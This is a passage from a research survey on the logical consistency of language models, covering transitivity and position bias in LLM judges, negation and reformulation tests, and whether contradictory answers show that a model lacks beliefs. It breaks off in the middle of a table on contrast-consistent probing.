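Order consistency correlated with agreement with people much more strongly than transitivity did. Across the ten models, the correlation is about 0.88 for order, 0.53 for transitivity and 0.16 for negation, calculated from the published scores for summaries. (The paper gives two order scores for one model, Phi-3-mini, and using the lower one reduces the order correlation to 0.72.) Liu and colleagues also found a strong link between order consistency and agreement with people for most models when they compared ten wordings of the same prompt. Part of this link is unavoidable, because a verdict that changes after a swap must be wrong in one of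 the two orders.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 model-task combinations and left it unchanged in the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different standards each time it writes out its reasons. Reasoning may also disturb a steady position bias that had kept the verdicts consistent with one another, but reasoning had a mixed effect on the order scores.

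### Cycles in a chatbot benchmark

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles in how GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers to the 805 user instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

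The table shows how often verdicts on three systems' answers broke transitivity. The columns without ties count strict cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

| Quality gaps between the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
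| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Strict cycles were therefore rare compared with the 25% rate that coin flips would produce. The higher figures include patterns that are not contradictions. If A ties with B and B ties with C, A can still beat C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Xu and colleagues count this pattern as a violation.

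GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few strict cycles, but that is not evidence that it judged well. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts. Xu and colleagues suspect that after the two orders were averaged, the verdicts depended on other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which never produces a cycle if the judge applies it every time.

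Position bias also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. For the three closely matched systems, its verdicts all stayed the same on only 217 of the 805 instructions when the order of the answers was swapped. Only one of its 68 violations occurred on those 217 instructions. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, but in this comparison only that one violation is evidence of another cause.

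Averaging both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44%, compared with judging each pair in a random order. The reduction was smallest for closely matched systems. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations, probably because a judge that picks the first answer both times produces a tie.

When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned step by step about the closely matched systems, it showed less position bias but violated transitivity more often. The number of instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 217 to 301, but violations rose from 68 to 153 and strict cycles from 23 to 47.

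Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme, which may explain this. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 0.9 probability of winning in one order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.6, a clear win. If reasoning turns these into 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.5, and a tiny difference decides the winner. Fewer verdicts may then change after a swap, but those that do are more likely to end in ties or arbitrary wins. This would also help reconcile the two papers, since Wang and colleagues report that reasoning makes severe position bias more common.

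### What a cycle does to a ranking

AlpacaEval ranks systems by how often they beat one fixed baseline. This works only if the choice of baseline does not affect the order. Suppose A beats B on 60% of instructions, B beats C on 60% and C beats A on 60%. C then ranks first if A is the baseline and last if B is.

| Baseline | A's score | B's score | C's score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
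| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

When three systems beat each other in a cycle, each comes first under one baseline and last under another. Xu and colleagues found such a cycle when they judged each pair of answers once, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. When they averaged the results from both orders, they found no such cycle among their 20 systems.

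Even without a cycle, a ranking can depend on which system is the baseline that the others are compared with. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they should do equally well against a third system. But GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only 20% kept the same rank with every baseline.

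They recommend comparing every system with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength βᵢ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

In the example with A, B and C, all three strengths are equal, which is a fairer summary than any of the three rankings. On the 20 real systems, the method raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. That correction had a larger effect, since AlpacaEval's correlation without it was 0.814.

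Comparing all pairs takes many matches, so Xu and colleagues also propose matching each new system mainly with others of similar strength. Each new system then needs about log₂ M matches on a leaderboard of M systems, or 5 instead of 19 when M is 20. This gave nearly the same correlation as comparing all pairs.

Sorting methods save comparisons by relying on transitivity. If P has beaten Q and Q has beaten R, they never compare P with R. Liu and colleagues report that more transitive judges produce better rankings with these methods, but their comparison of five models is weak evidence. Mistral-7B had a transitivity of 95.1% but produced the worst ranking, and ranking quality mostly followed how well the judges agreed with people.

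### Scoring each text separately

A judge that sees one text at a time cannot favour a position. If it gives each text a single number, its preferences cannot form a cycle either, because numbers have an order. Wang and colleagues compared separate scoring with pairwise judgement on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with a known preference. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o, the stronger judge, chose the preferred answer 88.0% of the time with separate scores and 90.5% with pairwise verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker judge, did better with separate scores, at 79.3% compared with 68.6%, and reasoning raised its pairwise result only to 74.2%.

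These results use the judge's full distribution of scores. On a scale from 1 to 9, a judge might give one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with 0.4, and another a 7 with 0.6 and a 5 with 0.4. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.2. The mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because it avoids ties. With GPT-4o and no reasoning, the most probable scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean favoured the right answer in 72% of those.

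Not every use of the distribution rules out cycles. Wang and colleagues also tried comparing how often a score drawn for one text would beat a score drawn for the other. Suppose each text can receive three scores with equal probability:

| Text | Possible scores | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | beats B in 5 of 9 combinations |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | beats C in 5 of 9 combinations |
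| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | beats A in 5 of 9 combinations |

This rule produces a cycle, whereas the means produce a three-way tie.

The distribution is also useful in pairwise judgement. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average of 0.65 still favours that answer. When Llama-3.1-8B could choose between the first answer, the second and a tie, merging the two distributions before taking the most probable verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. However, merging does not guarantee transitivity.

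### Removing cycles from the training data

A judge may learn inconsistency from its training examples. Liu and colleagues tested this with people's comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of the verdicts at random to imitate noisy data. Their method, REPAIR, gives each text a score of (wins − losses) / comparisons, ranks the texts by score and generates new comparisons that fit the ranking. In the earlier table of P, Q, R and S, the cells above the diagonal give P, Q and R scores of 1/3 each and S a score of −1, so the cycle among P, Q and R becomes a tie.

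| Training of Llama-3-8B | Agrees with people | Order | Negation | s(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 81.1% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 91.9% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 95.4% |
| REPAIR with "worse" questions | 69.7% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 95.2% |

Training on comparisons, even noisy ones, produced most of the gain in order consistency. Consistency under negation improved only when the training included questions about which text is worse. REPAIR doubled the amount of data, but transitivity and order consistency still improved with a sample of the original size. Agreement with people fell by about two points with that smaller sample.

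Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, removed conflicting verdicts instead of generating new ones. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 systems and drew an arrow for each preference, with arrows in both directions if the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Where the arrows formed a circle, they ranked those answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

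Among answers from seven other systems, the share in such a cycle fell from 64.3% with the full data to 50.5% with the filtered data. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the choice of what to remove mattered. But the filter also discards at least one verdict from every pair on which the teacher contradicted itself when the answer order was swapped, so some of the drop may come from reduced position bias. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points.

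For Qwen2.5-Max, 68% of answers were part of a cycle. This figure can't be compared with the 4 to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo, because one cycle can include all seven answers to a question, and verdicts that change when the answers are swapped help create cycles. Qwen2.5-Max, from 2025, is the newest judge in these four papers, so none of the rates describe the strongest judges of 2026.

### Whether a cycle can be reasonable

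People's preferences can form cycles too, as the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969. One reason is that "better" can combine several criteria. Suppose three answers rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria can produce a cycle without contradicting itself. For example, answer A might beat B on accuracy and brevity, B might beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C might beat A on clarity and brevity. The judge would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, applying the same rule each time. Xu and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when GPT-4-Turbo compares answers of similar quality.

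Their data give little support to the explanation that competing criteria cause the cycles. Such a cycle should persist when the order of presentation changes, but in only one of the 68 violations among closely matched systems did all the verdicts stay the same after the order changed. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced the violations only from 68 to 64, although Xu and colleagues think the checklists may have been too coarse.

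The explanation also cannot account for cycles on questions with a single standard, such as which of two events happened later. If event A happened after B, and B after C, then C cannot have happened after A. Yet GPT-3.5's immediate answers about story events contained a cycle in 14% of the five-event subsets that Liu and colleagues examined.

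## Several properties tested on the same models

If contradictions had a single cause, a model that handles negation badly should also handle swapped sentences and transitive chains badly, and a change that makes it more consistent on one property should help with the others. Researchers have to test several properties on the same models to check this.

### Fine-tuned models and early chatbots

Jang and colleagues ran 19 tests on 14 fine-tuned models, a smaller and a larger version of each of seven designs. Jang and Lukasiewicz later used some of these tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model broke a rule. In the first three columns, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the last column, it judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, ChatGPT said that "carry" has the same sense in a sentence about airwaves and one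 about sound over water, but a different sense in one about camping gear. It then contradicted itself by saying that the word has the same sense in the camping gear and airwaves sentences.

| Model | Paraphrase | Negation | Swapped sentences | Chain of word senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, larger version | 14.6% | 89.5% | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| BERT-large | 12.5% | 90.8% | 6.8% | 49.3% |
| Electra-large | 5.5% | 77.0% | 5.3% | 46.5% |
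| T5-large | 4.5% | 25.2% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 26.0% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 | 16.3% | 33.5% | 11.0% | 3.6% |

Among the 14 fine-tuned models, those that fail one test more often also tend, to some extent, to fail the others more often. Calculated from the published rates for the first task, the correlation is 0.68 between paraphrase and swapping failures, 0.62 between paraphrase and negation, and 0.45 between negation and swapping. These figures are rough because the models cover only seven designs, and the extreme results of GPT-2 and T5 strongly affect them.

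The two chatbots were far better at chains than the fine-tuned models but worse at ignoring the order of two sentences, even though that seems easier. Five people who each answered 30 such questions for Jang and colleagues had an inconsistency rate of 0.7%. ChatGPT, for example, judged two sentences equivalent in one order, calling "pizzas" a simplified version of "pepperoni pizzas", but in the other order it gave the type of pizza as a reason why they differed.

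The chatbots' negation rates include many pairs that the model had already judged wrongly before the negation. When Jang and Lukasiewicz counted only pairs that the model had first judged correctly, the rate fell to 7.0% for ChatGPT and 7.6% for GPT-4.

A model's measured consistency can depend more on the task than on the property being tested. BERT-large gave the same answer after a negation in 90.8% of cases when comparing sentences, but in only 11.7% on the NLI dataset SNLI. Jang and colleagues attribute this to a giveaway in SNLI's training data, where about 68% of the pairs with a negated hypothesis are labelled "contradiction". A model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", and it will look consistent on a test where that answer is always right. The gap between BERT-large's results on the two tasks was 2.8 times the gap between BERT-large and the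 best comparable model on the sentence task. Jang and colleagues conclude that such giveaways matter more than a model's design. The comparison assumes that the giveaway explains the whole difference between the tasks, but they also differ in other ways, such as the number of training examples.

Transitivity results show a similar split. The fine-tuned models broke the transitivity rules in 2.5 to 10.4% of cases on SNLI and in 45 to 53% on word senses, where random guessing would break them half the time. SNLI has about 80 times as many training examples, but this explains little of the gap. When Jang and colleagues cut SNLI's training data to the size of the word-sense set, Electra-large's violation rate rose only from 2.5% to 3.3%.

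### Whether the larger models were more consistent

Both papers conclude that increasing model size does not solve inconsistency. Jang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the smaller and larger versions in a large share of their comparisons. However, they trained each model only five times per task, so their tests could easily miss modest differences. In the published averages, the larger version was more consistent in 104 of 133 comparisons. Size evidently helped, but the larger BERT still had a negation rate of about 90% on the sentence task.

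GPT-4 did no better than ChatGPT in 77% of Jang and Lukasiewicz's comparisons. Each of their tests used between 140 and 290 items, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. On a second entailment dataset, GPT-4 changed its answer after a swap in 54.5% of cases with one prompt and 17.0% with another. Adding two worked examples to ChatGPT's prompt made most results worse.

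Even when GPT-4 had written the paraphrase itself, it changed its verdict in 12.5 to 22.0% of cases. The model made an error in each of these cases, because either the paraphrase changed the meaning or one of the two verdicts was wrong.

### Five versions of one question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* tests more recent models on several reformulations of the same question. Its 350 families, each made up of a base question and its reformulations, fall into seven categories of 50, such as nested negation, De Morgan's laws (rules for negating "and" and "or") and quantifiers ("all" and "some"). In one family, the base question gives a rule (if it is raining, the ground is wet) and a fact (it is raining), then asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".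 The double negation version asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

| Model | Base question correct | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice | Whole family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
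| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The three middle columns evidently show how often the model's answers to the base question and the reformulation were consistent with each other. The paper describes them as the share of families in which the model answered both correctly, but that cannot be right, because some figures are higher than the accuracy on the base questions alone.

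GPT-5.4-mini had trouble with reformulations that changed a question's logic but almost none with the passive voice. The published rates imply about 163 mismatched answers across 139 failed families, so at least three quarters of those families had a mismatch in only one of the four reformulations. If the model had struggled with particular subjects, it would have failed several versions of the same question.

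Putting questions in the passive voice lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about as much as the logical changes did. Accuracy on the base questions was a poor predictor of consistency, since GPT-5.4-mini tied for the highest accuracy but had the lowest family consistency.

Some of the supposedly equivalent versions are only loosely equivalent. In the family about whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, but the base question has no "if", so it has no contrapositive. The "passive" version asks whether a statement is accurate based on established facts, which isn't in the passive voice. The answers are still clear in this family, but the column headings don't reliably describe what the model had to do.

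The double negations also have a second reading. People can use "Is it not the case that …?" to ask for agreement, as they can with "Is it not correct that …?". Read this way, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" asks for agreement that cats are not mammals, so the right answer is no, which the test counts as wrong. The capital letters make the literal reading more likely, but the ambiguity may account for some of the errors.

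### Why reasoning helped one model and not the other

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points but left GPT-5.4's exactly where it was. The result for GPT-5.4 combines large changes in opposite directions:

| Category | Without reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
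| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Chains of several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |

Each category had 50 families. GPT-5.4 gained 36 families across the first three categories and lost 36 on quantifiers. Without the quantifier questions, its family consistency would have risen from 85.7% to 97.7%.

The loss comes from one answer, "cannot be determined", which GPT-5.4 gave to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and 119 with it. The benchmark counts all 119 as wrong, and the paper describes them as excessive caution about valid inferences.

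Whether they are errors depends on the questions. In modern formal logic, "All the students who cheated were expelled" is true even if nobody cheated, so it does not imply that some students were expelled, though it seems to. "Cannot be determined" would then be the correct answer, unless the question also includes the premise that someone cheated. If the benchmark contains many inferences from "all" to "some", high reasoning effort may have made GPT-5.4 interpret them more strictly than the people who set the labels. A more literal reading would also explain why the model improved so much on nested negation.

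But different labels would not remove all the contradictions. GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 double negations, 26 negated versions and 26 versions with a reworded quantifier, which leaves only 5 for the remaining version. So in at least 19 families, the model called the base question undecidable but gave a definite answer to the remaining version, which should be equivalent. Unless the rewrite changed the meaning, one of those two answers is wrong under any labelling.

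The two scores of 86.6% also measure different things, although 47 families failed in both cases. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got the base question wrong in only 4 families, so nearly all its failures involve a change of answer. With reasoning, it got 25 base questions wrong, and a family in which it answered "cannot be determined" five times would fail without any contradiction.

High reasoning effort does not necessarily have this effect on quantifiers. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 98.6% of all base questions correctly, so it could have gotten only a few of the quantifier questions wrong. Prompting a model to think step by step was no substitute for the reasoning setting. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 1.4 points, which is within sampling error, and did not change GPT-5.4's.

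### Longer problems

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests inverse relations and transitivity together, using chains of up to 1,024 people. Each prompt lists in random order who stands directly in front of whom, followed by a question about the two people at the ends. A second version of the prompt replaces sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" and puts the list in a new random order.

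In all three model families, the larger model gave the same answer to both versions more often. When the models answered immediately, the rate was 87.9% for GPT-4.1 and 72.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, 85.7% for GPT-5 and 67.1% for GPT-5-mini, and 72.1% and 57.3% for the larger and smaller Qwen3.5 models. Shuffling alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting all the sentences lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5, so most of the drop came from the inverse wording.

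Even the choice of words for the same relation mattered. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

Reasoning removed nearly all the errors, up to a point. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 at each level of reasoning effort.

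| Effort | Up to 1,024 people: original, inverse | Same answer | 2,048 people: original, inverse | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1%, 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0%, 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7%, 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5%, 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4%, 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0%, 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9%, 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0%, 65.0% | 67.0% |

The high agreement at low effort with 2,048 people is misleading. The model was often wrong, and after a correction for how often it said yes, its agreement was barely above chance.

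Length may not be the only cause of the failures on the longest lists, because Jiang and Zhai also changed how they wrote the prompts with 2,048 people. A model can also answer the question without following the chain. The person at the front appears in just one sentence, always as the one ahead, so the model only has to find that sentence. An error may therefore mean that the model lost track of one sentence in a very long text.

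Reasoning can also fail because the model runs out of tokens. When Qwen3.5-27B finished reasoning on both versions, its answers agreed 99.9% of the time. But it often reached its 24,000-token limit before finishing, and counting unfinished answers as disagreements lowers the agreement rate to 75.4%.

Reasoning gave less protection in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote the rules in multi-step problems. For example, "If Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" can become "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club". Other changes added double negations or applied De Morgan's laws. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed 21.1 to 37.5% of their answers under a mixture of these changes. Repeating the original problem produced about 20 percentage points less disagreement, so random sampling explains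 little of the inconsistency. Listing the equivalence rules in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail to recognise equivalence, and that the rewritten problems are not simply harder. They compared two rewritten versions and found that o3's answers changed from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.8%. Greater difficulty would have produced mostly changes from right to wrong. This argument works for the two rewritten versions but not for the comparison with the original problems, on which accuracy was up to 20 points higher. Some of that gap may come from the word "or", which people often take to mean "one or the other but not both". Under that reading, the rewritten rule about Carlos also implies that he stays out of the club if he is bad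 at soccer.

### Why larger base models can look less consistent

Richardson and colleagues tested base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The larger models did worse on two properties. The table shows how often a model's word probabilities satisfied a rule better than the chance baseline.

| Model | Negation | Transitivity | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
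| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 18.5% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 15.9% | 69.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 18.2% | 46.9% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 19.2% | 40.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 23.1% | 52.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.7% | 35.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 17.2% | 76.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 20.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% |

The scores fell because the larger Gemma models shifted from general to specific words, as in the earlier example of "flea" and "insect". Averaged over all the implications, the event probability of the specific word rose from 0.53 to 0.70 as model size increased, while that of the general word fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

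But the larger model in that example had also learned that *Ctenocephalides felis* is a flea, and a writer who knows the specific word will usually choose it. Suppose a model completes "A golden retriever is a …" with "dog" 90% of the time and "mammal" 5%. Converted to event probabilities, these become about 0.92 and 0.06. The rule "if dog, then mammal" then holds with a probability of only 0.14, well below its baseline of 0.75, even though the same model might say yes every time someone asks whether a golden retriever is a mammal.

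A second analysis supports this explanation. Richardson and colleagues rescored the items with a rule that requires every true statement to be acceptable, so a model gains nothing by giving the specific word a low probability. Under this rule, the transitivity score rose from 40.8% for the smallest Gemma model to 45.1% for the largest, and hardly changed for Qwen (58.9% to 59.6%). These figures have a different baseline from those in the table. Much of the small models' lead therefore came from not knowing the premises. Llama's score still fell from 64.5% to 51.3%, so the explanation may not cover every model. Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models reason worse.

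A direct test would use separate yes/no questions for each link and for the conclusion. GPT-5.4's perfect score on multi-step chains suggests better logic in a much stronger model, but those questions supplied the premises, so the model didn't have to recall them.

The negation scores are harder to dismiss. A model passes when a word's event probability is above one half in either the plain sentence or the negated one, but not both. If the two probabilities were unrelated and each equally likely to be above or below one half, the model would pass half the time. Scores near 20% mean that the probability is usually above one half in both sentences or in neither, and larger models do about the same. The scores don't separate these two kinds of failure. If "dog" has a low probability in both sentences, the model may be giving "retriever" a higher one. A high probability for "dog" in both means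 that the model has ignored the "not".

### Newer models

Tests of models newer than GPT-5.4 mostly cover one property at a time. For example, Yoon and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 only on negation. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compares formal and scientific presentations of a problem in six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended solution in all formal cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 92%. The scientific framing had a larger effect on the three Claude models than on the three GPT models, though the paper limits this finding to the six models tested. Neither study tests the same model on negation, swapped sentences and chains, so they cannot show whether these failures still occur together.

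## Whether contradictory answers show that a model has no belief

If a model accepts both a statement and its negation, at least one of its answers is wrong. Some people draw the stronger conclusion that the model has no belief on the matter at all. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To believe something is to hold it true under any wording.
2. Language models change their answers when the wording changes.
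3. Therefore, language models do not believe the answers they give.

### Whether a belief has to survive every rewording

People do not meet this standard either. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most of the first group chose a programme that would certainly save 200 people over a gamble. Most of the second group rejected the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would die. Because each group saw only one description and the question concerned a choice, the experiment does not show anyone contradicting a belief about a fact. The 1978 study of everyday categories comes closer, because students often changed their answers about items such as bookends between sessions. They clearly had beliefs about furniture, though some may have had no settled belief about whether bookends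 are furniture.

A new wording can also carry new evidence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) mentions a suggestion by the economists Gilboa and colleagues that people in framing experiments draw conclusions from what the experimenter mentions and leaves out. A model's answer can likewise depend on anything in the prompt. This doesn't justify different answers to rewordings such as "premiered on" and "originally aired on", which give no reason to name a different network.

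People are also far more consistent than many models on plain questions. The people Jang and colleagues tested almost never contradicted themselves, while GPT-4 changed about one in nine of its verdicts when the order of two sentences was reversed. Human framing effects therefore show that belief is compatible with some inconsistency, but not with unlimited inconsistency.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, treat belief as a matter of degree. They adopt Newen and Starzak's definition of a belief as a state that carries information and is separate from any desire. Under this definition, a believer should be able to combine its beliefs with its goals and other information, revise them when it learns something new, and keep them organised and reasonably consistent. Hase and colleagues argue that a strict threshold for these properties would exclude many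 things people sincerely say they believe. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats coherence as a matter of degree, and as insufficient without other criteria, such as accuracy and whether the model uses the information.

A belief can be strong without being stable. For example, a model might give a claim a probability of 0.95 but lower it to 0.4 after reading another claim that it does not reject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures strength and stability separately. It finds little exact coherence in the models it tests, but treats departures from coherence as something to study rather than a reason to stop speaking of belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' stated probabilities with their decisions, and argues that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules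 of probability.

Hase and colleagues adopt another view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that it makes sense to speak of a belief if doing so helps to predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder tested how well a single inferred belief predicts a model's outputs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that predictability generally rises with capability. By this standard, a belief that fits a model's yes/no answers under 19 of 20 wordings describes the model well, while one that fits 11 of 20 predicts the answers hardly better than a coin flip would.

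Some critics would deny that even a perfectly consistent language model has beliefs, because it only predicts which words follow others. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. Experiments are then needed to find out whether a model does this.

### Where models change their answers

The premise that models change their answers is true for some questions but not others. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 100 million parameters and measured how often they gave the same answer to two wordings of a question.

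| Dataset | All questions | Original answer wrong | Original answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE (questions such as "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?") | 69.5% | 61.4% | 91.8% |
| Wikidata5m (incomplete facts about people) | 25.8% | 24.6% | 37.2% |

The models rarely changed a correct answer on zsRE. Most of the answers that changed were wrong to begin with, and a person who has to guess twice may also guess differently. Contradictory answers do show a lack of belief in such cases, since a guess does not express a belief. The Wikidata5m figures are harder to interpret because some of its items, such as the awards a person has won, have several correct answers.

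Hase and colleagues also tested pairs of linked statements, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model judged the first statement correctly, it also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. But when it got the second statement wrong, it rejected the first, as logic requires, only 16.5% of the time. Since the first statements are apparently all true, both figures seem to reflect the same contradictions, measured first as a share of accepted first statements and then as a share of errors on second statements. Out of 1,000 accepted first statements, a model would get the second one wrong in about 144 cases, which would make up 83.5% of its roughly 172 errors on second statements. The link between the two viper statements depends on an unstated fact, that vertebrates have brains, which a model may not have learned.

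Another experiment tested whether the models' answers were organised as beliefs should be. Hase and colleagues retrained a model to reverse its verdict on one factual claim at a time, then checked its verdicts on the other claims in a set of 10,444. Verdicts on claims with no visible connection to the edited one also changed. One edit in twenty made at least 211 correct verdicts wrong. Some of these changes may come from the editing method, because retraining alters weights the model also uses for other claims.

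Newer models' consistency also varies from one kind of question to another. GPT-4.1, for example, was much less stable under rewording on SimpleQA's factual questions than on mathematics problems. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models in five families revise their probabilities more coherently given new evidence. Contradictory answers can therefore show at most that a particular model has no firm belief about a particular question.

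A model may give a wrong answer because it fails to express information it has. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus, on negated statements about cities and countries. Both answered "False" almost every time, yet probes of their hidden states separated the true statements from the false ones about as well as the test could measure. Fine-tuning the models on example answers greatly improved their own answers, while the probes' results stayed at the same high level.

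### Searching for one answer behind the outputs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such information without using any correct answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right:

1. They add "yes" to a question such as "Are cats mammals?" to make one text and "no" to make another, and record the model's activations at the end of each.
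2. They subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. This should keep the probe from simply detecting which word is there.
3. A probe turns the activations φ for each text into a value between 0 and 1, using p = σ(θ·φ + b). The weights θ and the constant b are the same for every text.
4. They adjust θ and b to minimise a loss, averaged over all the questions.

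The loss for one question, with p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text, is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises values that do not add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one value is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
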